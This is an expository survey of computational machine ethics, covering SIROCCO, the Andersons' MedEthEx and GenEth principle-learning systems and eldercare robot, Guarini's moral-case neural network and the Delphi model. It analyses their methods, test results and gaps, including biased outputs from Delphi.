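*The Engineering Ethics Coach* (2025) describes a custom chatbot that follows the same policy, built for an undergraduate course in engineering economy. Its developers supplied it with the NSPE code and specially prepared cases. It guided students through an analysis and criticised their work without revealing solutions. Twenty-five students used it in a structured exercise.

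SIROCCO gives its user material to read, while the chatbot responds to what the student has written. A student who overlooks a conflict of interest needs the chatbot's kind of help, because a list of precedents is useful only to someone who can see why each one is relevant.

### Whether the program should decide

Rauch (2025) points out in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* that McLaren and Ashley designed SIROCCO to assist human decisions and leave the ethical judgment to people. Rauch intends the same for ProEthica.

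The difficulties McLaren lists in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* support this restraint. Besides abstract principles and conflicting theories, McLaren stresses that ethical questions affect people deeply. The beliefs people use to answer them vary widely, are not fully understood and are often bound up with religion. A program that issued a verdict would have to rely on some of these beliefs over others, perhaps without its builders noticing. A program that retrieves cases can serve users who disagree about the foundations of ethics, just as Toulmin's commissioners could discuss a case together despite such differences.

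Retrieval can influence an engineer's decision because the board's opinions contain rulings. An engineer who describes a problem and receives a nearly identical case in which the board found misconduct has in effect received the board's verdict. If the program had ranked a more lenient ruling first, the engineer might have acted differently. Showing precedents with opposing outcomes, as HYPO does, would reduce this influence.

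Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, ultimately want a machine that follows an ethical principle itself and uses it to choose among possible actions. They argue that such a machine, unlike one trained to give correct answers without any principle, could justify its actions by citing the principle and use it as a guide in situations its designers had not foreseen.

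The Andersons reject the objection that machines cannot be moral agents because they lack consciousness or free will. They argue that those qualities may be necessary for holding a machine responsible, but that a machine can do the right thing and give an acceptable justification without them. They also think a machine could be more impartial than people, who tend to favour themselves.

They respond to disagreement about ethics by starting with medicine, where there is less of it. They argue that people have discussed so many actual medical cases that a consensus is emerging on the right action in many dilemmas, partly because everyone can defend the patient's health as a goal. McLaren's worries about rival theories have less force there, provided that the consensus is real and the principle is applied only where it holds.

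Much of the dispute depends on who will be present when the decision is made. An engineer with a difficult client can spend an evening reading three past opinions, and has a professional duty to make up their own mind. A robot that brings a patient medicine has to do something when the patient refuses it, even if no nurse is in the room. Giving the patient a list of relevant cases wouldn't help, so the robot's designers must either give it a way to decide or ensure it can always reach a person in time.

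## GenEth: deriving principles from cases ethicists agree on

GenEth is a program that derives a general principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. A machine can then use the principle to choose between actions without searching for a similar past case. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built GenEth for machines such as the medicine robot, which cannot always leave the verdict to a person as McLaren's SIROCCO does.

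### Duties that conflict

The Andersons began with a theory that has only one duty. Their early program JEREMY followed Jeremy Bentham's view that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure after subtracting displeasure. A user rated how pleasant each action would be for each person, from −2 to 2, and how likely that was. The program multiplied the two numbers and added up the results. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) explain that they gave up this theory, though it is easy to compute, because it can justify killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists think is wrong.

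They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself.

Such duties conflict, as in an everyday example from Anderson and Anderson's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their gutters today. As you are leaving, a friend whose car has broken down calls to ask for a lift and reminds you that you owe a favour. Ross's theory identifies the duties on each side, but leaves you to decide by intuition which should take priority. This doesn't help a machine, and it doesn't help people much either, since they may have different intuitions or none, and may favour whichever duty suits them.

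The Andersons wanted a principle that settles such conflicts. They borrowed John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which one generalises from judgments about particular cases, tests the result on further cases and revises it. A learning program could do the generalising.

### MedEthEx

Their first attempt, MedEthEx, dealt with one dilemma. When a competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker has recommended, should the worker accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind?

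Three duties matter here: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. The treatment may prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, and it may improve the patient's life not at all, somewhat or greatly. The refusal may be fully autonomous or not, for example because the patient has been misinformed. There are 18 possible combinations, and MedEthEx learned from four of them.

| Refusal | Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | Fully autonomous? | Agreed answer |
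|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, refused on long-standing religious grounds | Severe | Great | Yes | Accept |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, refused because of false rumours | None | Some | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, refused by a patient who denies having cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, refused out of depression | None | Great | No | Try again |

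The answers came from the project's own ethicist and from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. MedEthEx used these four cases to derive the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and would lead either to any harm or to the loss of a great benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that the principle also gives the right answer in the other 14 combinations. Anderson and Anderson believe nobody had stated it before.

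Of the 14 answers the program derived from four cases, 12 follow a fortiori and needed no new principle. For example, if a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the worker should also accept one that will do less harm. That argument alone covers eight combinations. The other two answers concern refusals that are not fully autonomous and would cause some or severe harm, with no other benefit at stake. The program inferred that harm alone justifies trying again, which is plausible, but none of the four cases establishes it.

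The Andersons had proved that giving each duty a weight and adding up the scores would not work, and two of the training cases show why. On their scale, accepting the religious refusal is 3 points better for autonomy and 4 points worse for both harm and benefit. Since accepting is right, 3 points of autonomy must outweigh 4 of harm and 4 of benefit together. In the chemotherapy case, trying again is right, and it is 2 points worse for autonomy and 2 points better for both harm and benefit. So a point of autonomy must weigh less than a point of harm plus a point of benefit, and no set of weights can satisfy both conditions. The problem depends partly on the scale, because a much higher score for a fully autonomous decision would remove it.

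### Features, duties and principles

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale. GenEth, the successor that Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, introduced, builds both up in conversation with an ethicist. It uses five kinds of item:

- A feature is an ethically relevant aspect of an action, such as harm. A positive whole number records how far it is present and a negative one how far it is absent.
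- A duty is an obligation to minimise or maximise a feature. Its score is positive if an action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it.
- An action is a list of duty scores.
- A case is the difference between two actions. To get it, GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one.
- A principle is a set of alternative clauses. Each clause sets a lower bound on the difference for each duty, and one action is preferable to another if it meets every bound in at least one clause.

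A lower bound can be negative. For example, a bound of −1 on autonomy means an action may be up to one point worse than its rival for autonomy and still satisfy the clause.

GenEth finds the clauses by inductive logic programming, a machine-learning method that looks for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Each case provides one example of each kind. If the ethicist prefers the first action, the difference between the first action and the second is the positive example, and the same difference with its signs reversed is the negative one.

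Anderson and Anderson chose this method because it can work with few examples, and cases that ethicists agree on are scarce, like precedents in law. It also lets a machine trace an action to a clause, and that clause to the cases it was derived from. Statistical methods that handle equally complex relationships usually can't do this.

### Learning from the driving cases

In the main worked example, a car's driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take control or leave the driver in charge.

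In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead, and the car should not interfere. In the second, the driver is weaving in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over.

| | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: leave the driver in charge (better) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 1: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
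| **Difference in case 1** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2: take control (better) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver in charge | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Difference in case 2** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

GenEth starts with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other. With scores between −1 and 1, the lowest possible difference is −2, so it sets every bound at −2. Then it raises the bounds:

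1. After case 1, it must cover (0, 0, 2) and exclude the reverse, (0, 0, −2). Raising the bound on autonomy to −1 does both.
2. Case 2 adds a positive example, (0, 2, −2), and a negative one, (0, −2, 2). GenEth resets the bounds to −2, then raises those for staying in lane and autonomy to −1. This excludes both negative examples, but it also excludes case 2 itself, in which the better action is 2 points worse for autonomy.
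3. To cover case 2, GenEth adds a second clause. It raises the bound on staying in lane to 1, the lowest value that keeps out both negative examples, and leaves the other bounds at −2.

An action is now preferable if it is no more than one point worse both for staying in lane and for autonomy, or if it is at least one point better for staying in lane.

Four more cases bring in the speed limit and imminent harm to people. The table gives the differences in favour of the better action.

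| Case | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger | Leave in charge | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver is far over the limit with no apparent excuse | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

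From all six cases, GenEth derived a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

- It is at least 1 point better for staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better for preventing a collision.
- It is at least 1 point better for preventing imminent harm.
- It is at least 1 point better for keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 point worse for preventing harm.
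- It is no more than 1 point worse for staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

These clauses cover all six positive examples and none of the six negative ones. In Anderson and Anderson's summary, staying in lane matters, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

The clause on speed is broader than the case behind it. The driver in case 5 was far over the limit, and the difference was 4 points, but the clause requires a difference of only 1 point. If mild speeding scores one point against the driver, as the hospital trip does, then under the clause the car should also take control from someone slightly over the limit. That does not follow a fortiori from case 5, because mild speeding is a weaker reason to interfere. An ethicist who agreed with all six verdicts could reasonably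 reject the verdict on mild speeding.

### When two cases contradict each other

Sometimes an ethicist enters a case with the same scores as an earlier one but the opposite answer, so no principle can fit both. GenEth reports the contradiction, and the ethicist must change one of the answers, add a feature that separates the cases, or use a finer scale for an existing feature.

Both kinds of addition came up when GenEth relearned a version of the medical principle for medication reminders. The choice was whether a machine should notify an overseer when a patient will not take a medicine on time. The machine should respect the refusal if the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, but notify the overseer if it would make debilitating symptoms vanish. The ethicist had scored the benefit as 1 in both cases, so they looked identical. Scoring the larger benefit as 2 resolved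 the contradiction.

In another case, the benefit was small, but the patient did not respond to the reminder. The ethicist thought the machine should notify someone, even though the scores were the same as in the case where the patient had refused a small benefit. This time the ethicist added a feature, interaction with the patient, and GenEth inferred a duty to maximise it.

A lawyer who distinguishes a precedent does much the same thing, and both methods are weak because people can reconcile almost any two verdicts if they may add a feature whenever they need one. If an ethicist had answered one of the cases carelessly, a new feature could hide the mistake. GenEth can detect that two answers conflict, but an ethicist has to judge whether the feature that separates the cases matters morally.

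### A gap in the driving principle

Suppose someone steps into the road. The next lane is clear, but the driver carries straight on. The car can take control and leave the lane, which spares the person, or leave the driver in charge, stay in lane and hit them. None of the six cases presents this choice. Scored on the same scale, it looks like this:

| | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Preventing harm |
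|---|---|---|---|
| Take control and leave the lane | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in lane and hit the person | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Difference in favour of leaving the lane** | **−2** | **−2** | **2** |
| **Difference in favour of staying in lane** | **2** | **2** | **−2** |

Leaving the lane scores 2 points higher on preventing harm, so the third clause makes it preferable. But staying in the lane scores 2 points higher on lane-keeping, so the first clause makes that preferable too. The first clause would hold however badly the person was hurt, because it sets no limit on harm.

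This result is calculated from the published clauses, and the Andersons do not report it. It does not depend on the scores for autonomy, because neither clause has a bound on that duty. Counting hitting the person as a collision would not change the result either, because the first clause has no bound on collisions.

When each of two actions beats the other under a different clause, as here, neither is preferable, and the principle gives "no ethical justification" for choosing between them, according to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018). *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) allows a machine to choose any of the actions tied for first place. A car that followed the printed principle could therefore hit the person.

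The gap exists because GenEth raises a bound only to exclude a negative example. Staying in lane harmed no one in any of the six cases, so GenEth didn't have to limit the first clause. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases can't cover everything an assisted-driving system might face, and they expect more cases to refine it. If an ethicist entered the case of the person in the road, GenEth could close the gap by adding a condition to the first clause that the action is no more than 1 point worse for preventing harm. The principle would then fit all seven cases.

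Other gaps would remain. The second clause has no bound on harm either, so the principle also does not rank wrecking the car against injuring a person. Staying in lane and hitting a parked car ties with leaving the lane to avoid it. The scores in the six cases allow 18,225 combinations of differences, and in about 71 percent of them each action counts as preferable to the other. This figure shows that six cases leave most of the range unsettled, but it does not measure how often a car would be unable to choose, because many of these combinations will never occur on a road.

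An ethicist who thought of this case would easily see that the car should leave its lane, but it is harder to think of the case before the car meets it. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged this risk when they described MedEthEx. A clause may cover cases unlike any that an ethicist has judged, and the program treats its answers in those cases as correct until someone supplies a counterexample, which for a car could be an accident. GenEth helps ethicists think of such cases by suggesting what type of case might refine the principle further.

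GenEth's principle for driving never leaves a comparison between two actions open, because at least one of them always satisfies some clause. Precedential constraint doesn't settle every case, so a robot that followed it could refer the unsettled ones to a person.

Other researchers have designed systems that keep adding cases. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) proposes an agent that starts with general rules, receives facts and ethical evaluations from a trainer, and uses inductive logic programming to work out the detailed rules that experts could not write in advance. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) describes the same approach for chatbots, which begin with annotated cases and keep learning. This closes gaps sooner, provided someone notices the bad decision and labels it correctly.

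### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, the Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test, modeled on Alan Turing's proposal for testing machine intelligence. An ethicist and the machine respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicist's.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: medication reminders, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 percent) matched GenEth's principles. Most of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question, and all five agreed with it on 17.

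Two things make that result less impressive. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions were also training cases, which the principles were built to fit. On those questions, the test measures whether other ethicists share the verdicts that went into the program, not how well the program generalises. Only 11 questions were new. In the worst case, with all 17 disagreements on those questions, the four outside ethicists would have agreed with the program on 27 of 44 answers, or 61 percent. The real figure may be much higher.

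Anderson and Anderson think they could improve the result by rewording the questions to reflect the relevant features more pointedly. Clearer questions would remove some misunderstandings, but drawing attention to the features GenEth uses would also steer the ethicists toward its answer, making higher agreement weaker evidence.

The small panel of ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering a refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. It comes from the field where the Andersons expected the most agreement. They reply that a machine is unlikely to work in such a sensitive area anyway, and that agreement was clearer in the other three areas. But the result suggests that they overestimated the consensus in the field they knew best. They had treated a book and one project ethicist as enough to establish what ethicists think about such refusals.

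A high score also would not have ruled out the gap in the driving principle, because neither of the two new driving questions involved a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety. One concerned a driver slightly over the speed limit, and the other concerned a driver braking for a hay bale with no vehicle behind.

### The eldercare robot

The Andersons have also put their principles into robots. In a Scientific American article, they describe a Nao, a small humanoid robot, that decides how often to remind a patient to take a medicine and when to accept a refusal. Before it started work, an overseer entered when the medicine was due, how much harm missing it could do, how many hours that harm would take to develop, how much good the medicine could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot adjusted its duty scores as time passed, so it might accept a refusal at noon but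 not three hours later.

By 2018 the project had a more capable design. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) presents versions for a simulated and a physical robot, and a journal article, *GenEth* (2018), restates the case for basing such machines on a consensus of ethicists. According to Liao and colleagues, the robot has six possible actions, seven duties and a principle with ten clauses. It reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low. A decision tree, which a program derived from the project ethicist's examples, then assigns duty scores to each action. The robot uses the principle to rank the actions and performs the highest-ranked one.

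In their example, a medication reminder is due, the robot has given it, the patient has refused the medicine, and the robot's battery is full. The table lists the actions from best to worst and omits two duties on which every action scores 0.

| Action | Honouring commitments | Staying ready for work | Preventing harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will tell an overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
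| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Try to engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot ranks warning and notifying above its other actions because only they help to prevent harm. It ranks warning above notifying because warning intrudes less on the patient's autonomy. The robot reaches this sensible response without a nurse in the room.

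The ethicist influenced the result through both the verdicts used to derive the principle and the examples used to build the decision tree. If the tree gave "notify" a score of −1 for autonomy, "notify" would tie with "warn", and the robot could go straight to the overseer. Consensus about the best action in each training case would not reveal such an error.

The ten-clause principle has gaps as well. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it is at least 2 points better at preventing the patient from staying immobile for too long, provided it is not much worse for honouring commitments or doing good. The clause sets no limit on harm, so an action could be 4 points worse at preventing harm, the largest difference the scale allows, and still be preferable. No clause supports the opposite ranking. Immobility deserves a high priority because a patient who does not move may have collapsed,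 but it is hard to believe that ethicists would rank it above every harm. The robot's six actions may never produce this combination, but if they did, no tie would reveal the problem.

According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth can explain a choice by stating how two options compared on each feature and citing the principle. The robot could not yet explain its choices, because much of what determined them was implicit in the decision tree and the sorting. Liao and colleagues therefore converted its scores and clauses into explicit arguments. In the example, the argument for notifying the overseer fails because one clause makes warning preferable, and the robot could give that as its reason. Their method can also detect conflicting facts, such as sensor readings that the robot's battery is both low and fully charged.

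### Acting only where ethicists agree

GenEth depends on agreement among ethicists, and the Andersons accept that a machine should therefore not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they add that it is unfair to reject machine ethics because people cannot agree about certain extreme dilemmas. They expect consensus in the areas where machines will mostly work, since people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

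This is a reasonable rule about what to build. A hospital can decline to use a robot that decides whether to press a patient about chemotherapy and still use one that fetches water. Anderson and Anderson accept that the rule will prevent some uses of machines that people would like.

The rule of deciding only where ethicists agree is much harder to follow once the machine is running. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, point out that not making a choice is itself a choice. A car that stops deciding because ethicists disagree will still hit something. The machine also cannot recognise a disputed situation, because its principle comes only from agreed cases and a disputed case yields a list of scores like any other. A tie may indicate a dispute, but the case of the person in the road also produced a tie, even though nobody would dispute the answer.

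A more workable rule would add a default action, such as calling a nurse or slowing down, for doubtful situations. Ethicists would have to agree on the default too, but that may be easier, because people who disagree about whether to challenge a patient's refusal can still agree that a nurse should decide.

GenEth also requires more agreement than its builders' emphasis on verdicts suggests. According to Liao and colleagues, ethicists must agree on which features matter in a case, how far each action satisfies or violates the duties, and which action is better. Toulmin's commissioners, who could not agree on their reasons, would have met only the last condition. GenEth cannot use a verdict without the features behind it, so people with an incompletely theorized agreement would have to agree on more before GenEth could learn from it. The Andersons see this as a benefit because the scores would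 show whether people disagree about the features, their degrees or their relative importance, which may help them resolve the disagreement.

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan doubts that ethicists can agree this much. They disagree about which principles to give a machine, and those who share a principle still interpret it differently. Arvan uses GenEth as an example. Rigid definitions of terms such as "harm" would make a machine act mechanically, while loose ones would leave loopholes. A machine that learned the meanings from human behaviour would copy human failings. GenEth's scores can also hide differences in interpretation. Two ethicists might both give an action 1 point for respecting autonomy, even though one means that the patient gets what he wants and the other means that he understands what he is refusing.

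Hooker and Kim object to relying on intuitions at all. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details swayed people's judgments, and argue that professional ethicists do no better. They admit in a footnote that their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because the research they cite compares ethicists' behaviour with their stated beliefs and does not test their intuitions about cases.

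Hooker and Kim also object to how the Andersons' system would handle autonomy. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. They argue that the system would need to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but only −2 if there were a single shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a program that added up scores, as JEREMY did, but GenEth does not. In MedEthEx, one clause protects a fully autonomous refusal however much harm or benefit is at stake. A clause for the manager could work in the same way, though GenEth would learn it only if someone entered the right case.

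Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons. For example, an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to an appointment on time relies on other ambulance drivers not doing the same, because the city would stop the practice if every driver in a hurry did it. This test doesn't require a panel of ethicists, but it does require people to accept a broadly Kantian theory, and disagreement about theories is why GenEth starts from cases.

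Chen, Arkin and colleagues respond to the same disagreement in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* by giving a robot cases drawn from several ethical frameworks. Designers then don't have to pick one theory in advance, but the robot still needs a way to choose when the frameworks recommend different actions.

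## Guarini's network and Delphi: learning moral verdicts without stated principles

GenEth turns ethicists' verdicts into clauses that people can read. Other researchers have trained neural networks on moral verdicts without extracting any principle. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. During training, a program compares the network's answers with the recorded verdicts and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In 2006, Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, trained a network on a few dozen invented cases of killing and letting die. In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trained one on 1.7 million judgments about everyday life.

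### Jack and Jill

Guarini's *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) describes cases in which Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include at least one motive or consequence.

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | Impermissible |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | Impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent; many innocent lives are saved | Permissible |

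According to Wallach, the 2006 network learned from 22 cases and then classified another 38 fairly well. But it could judge men and women differently unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things.

A later version, which Guarini described in 2013, has six possible motives and eight possible consequences. The network receives a case one phrase at a time, first "Jill", then "kills", then "Jack", and so on. Eight input units receive each phrase as a pattern of numbers. Another 24 units combine it with a stored copy of their own previous values, which serves as a working memory. A single output unit gives the verdict, 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. Training worked far better when the network had to produce a verdict at each stage of the case instead of only at the end. For instance, it might have to judge "Jill kills Jack" impermissible, then reverse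 that verdict when "in self-defence" arrives.

CATO's designers specified which side each factor favours, whereas Guarini's network had to learn from the verdicts alone whether revenge counts for or against an action. Guarini still chose the phrases, so the network cannot take account of anything else, such as a promise or the victim's age.

Guarini trained this version on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. If a case could have any combination of motives and consequences, there would be 65,536 possible cases, so the training set covered fewer than one in a thousand. After training, the network's internal representations of the 326 cases split along a single axis into permissible and impermissible groups. This clear separation does not show how many ethicists would accept the network's verdicts.

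### Moral particularism

Guarini built the network to explore a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a leading defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. Dancy thinks moral questions have right answers. But in his version of particularism, as Marrone (2021) explains in *A particularistic moral mind*, there are no general moral principles to apply, and being moral is not a matter of having them.

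Guarini distinguishes two kinds of principle. A total standard settles a case by deduction. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jill killed Jack, she did wrong, whatever else is true. A contributory standard only adds weight to one side. If "killing is wrong" is a contributory standard, it counts against what Jill did, but self-defence may outweigh it. CATO's factors work much like contributory standards.

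Dancy rejects both kinds and holds that the significance of a fact depends on the rest of the situation. Pleasure is usually a reason to do something, for example, but a torturer's pleasure is no reason to torture. The jogger who dislikes heat and rain separately but enjoys them together is another example.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith questioned whether anyone could learn right from wrong if Dancy were correct. A child has to extend a limited number of examples to new situations, which seems to require a general pattern. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how to do this without moral rules. Guarini wrote no moral rules into his network, but he argues that contributory standards describe its behaviour well.

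The evidence comes from an argument about abortion that the philosopher Judith Thomson made in 1971. She asked readers to imagine waking up in hospital connected to a violinist. Music lovers have kidnapped you because the violinist needs your kidneys and will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson argued that if you may walk away, a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, since in both cases someone has used force to make one life depend on another. Some people accept the first conclusion but reject the second because they see walking away as letting die and abortion as killing.

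Guarini trained the network to give those two verdicts, then examined a case in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, avoiding nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classed this as impermissible, as trained. But by one measure, its internal representation of the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, because many permissible training cases involved the same burdens. Guarini concludes that these considerations still counted in Jill's favour, although the killing outweighed them. Something similar may happen in people who condemn abortion after rape and are then surprised by the force of Thomson's argument.

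The result may depend on the measure of similarity. Guarini used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely a group of cases is spread in each direction, and acknowledged that it is not always obvious which measure is best. The result also has no bearing on whether abortion is wrong, because the network learned its similarities from verdicts a person chose.

### Changing a verdict

In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, Guarini (2006) concluded that a network might be able to classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them was more of a problem. Someone persuaded by Thomson has to notice that two cases are alike, look for a difference that would justify treating them differently and, on finding none, decide which verdict to give up. The network's internal distances might help with the first step, but not with the others. The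 network would repeat its verdict on Jill until a person decided that the verdict was wrong and retrained it. Guarini objected that people who build an agent that cannot question its initial cases are assuming that their own morals and engineering are perfect.

People revise verdicts by giving reasons. Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) argues that such reasons must be surveyable, meaning short and simple enough for someone to think through, as "killing counts against an action" is. A computer might be able to use a principle that filled a thousand encyclopaedia volumes, but nobody could cite it in an argument. The philosopher Paul Churchland, who explains moral learning in terms of neural networks, also accepted that they do not replace moral argument, and wrote that moral thinkers would still have to do substantive moral theory (Churchland 1998).

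People are limited in how well they can keep their verdicts consistent. Guarini points out that 100 cases produce about a million statements of the form "case A is more like case B than like case C". Checking them for consistency with a truth table would take 2 to the power of 1,000,000 steps. But each statement means that one distance is shorter than another, so a program only has to look for statements that form a circle, which it can do quickly.

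Guarini's other objection is harder to answer. A program that reports only that one set of verdicts is more coherent than another would not help someone with a hard case, who needs to know which similarities and differences matter.

### Delphi's judgment bank

By 2021, researchers could train networks with billions of weights on ordinary English, so they no longer had to restrict cases to Jack and Jill. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, which returns a short verdict on a described situation. Delphi labels helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong.

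Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines four existing datasets. The figures come from the journal version of the research, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Examples | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Judgments of everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Moral and immoral actions in short stories |
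| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts that may express prejudice |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Clear-cut everyday situations |

The judgments came from crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, and the researchers added them to the Norm Bank unchanged. Most of these workers were educated white Americans. The bank contains fewer independent judgments than its size suggests, because the researchers used software to make additional examples from existing ones. For instance, they changed "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi had to learn to reject. They also turned descriptions into questions and combined actions with different contexts.

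The researchers built Delphi on a Google language model with 11 billion weights that had already been given extra training in common sense. Moral judgments often require such knowledge. For example, judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does.

### What more cases fixed

In the main test, three crowdworkers assessed each of Delphi's answers to 1,000 examples excluded from its training data. At least two of the three found the answer plausible in 92.8 percent of cases. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent without examples in its prompt and 82.8 percent with them, and the later GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully teach a model to predict people's moral judgments.

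The comparison favours Delphi because the test examples came from the same collection as its training data. GPT-3 gained more than 22 points from at most 30 examples, so GPT-4 might have closed much of the gap with a similar number. All these models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

Delphi reached 86.9 percent accuracy with about 1,700 examples, a thousandth of its training data, and 93.2 percent with all of it, so a thousand times as many examples roughly halved the error rate. A training set that mixed simple actions, such as speaking, with more detailed ones, such as speaking loudly in a library, worked better than a set seven times as large that contained only simple actions.

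The researchers also wrote 259 new situations to test how added details changed Delphi's verdicts. The verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5 percent of cases by a similar amount. None of the earlier ethics programs could handle such a range of situations. Delphi's users could type a sentence instead of encoding each dilemma by hand, as Truth-Teller's users had to.

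### Where Delphi failed

Visitors to Delphi's public website soon found strange verdicts. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. These verdicts are consistent, since spending more never gets a better one, but the line is oddly high, somewhere above $15 million, and Delphi cannot give a reason for putting it there.

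Other visitors got racist, sexist or pro-genocidal answers, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also had trouble with illegal acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Delphi's knowledge of customs was uneven. It correctly labelled a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France but rude in Vietnam, yet it called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

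To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They then repeated the test with "should" added to each statement. The table shows how often Delphi and an improved version, Delphi+, gave the wrong answer.

| | "Have the right" | "Should have the right" |
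|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Delphi+ | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Delphi's 1.3 percent error rate amounts to about 105 errors. Delphi erred most often on groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people, and on people from places such as the Middle East and North Korea. It made no errors on gender or sexual orientation.

Adding the word "should" removed most of Delphi's errors. This may be partly because "have the right" can describe the law in force, and some governments do deny people these rights. Even with "should", Delphi still gave wrong answers about homeless people and people from North Korea.

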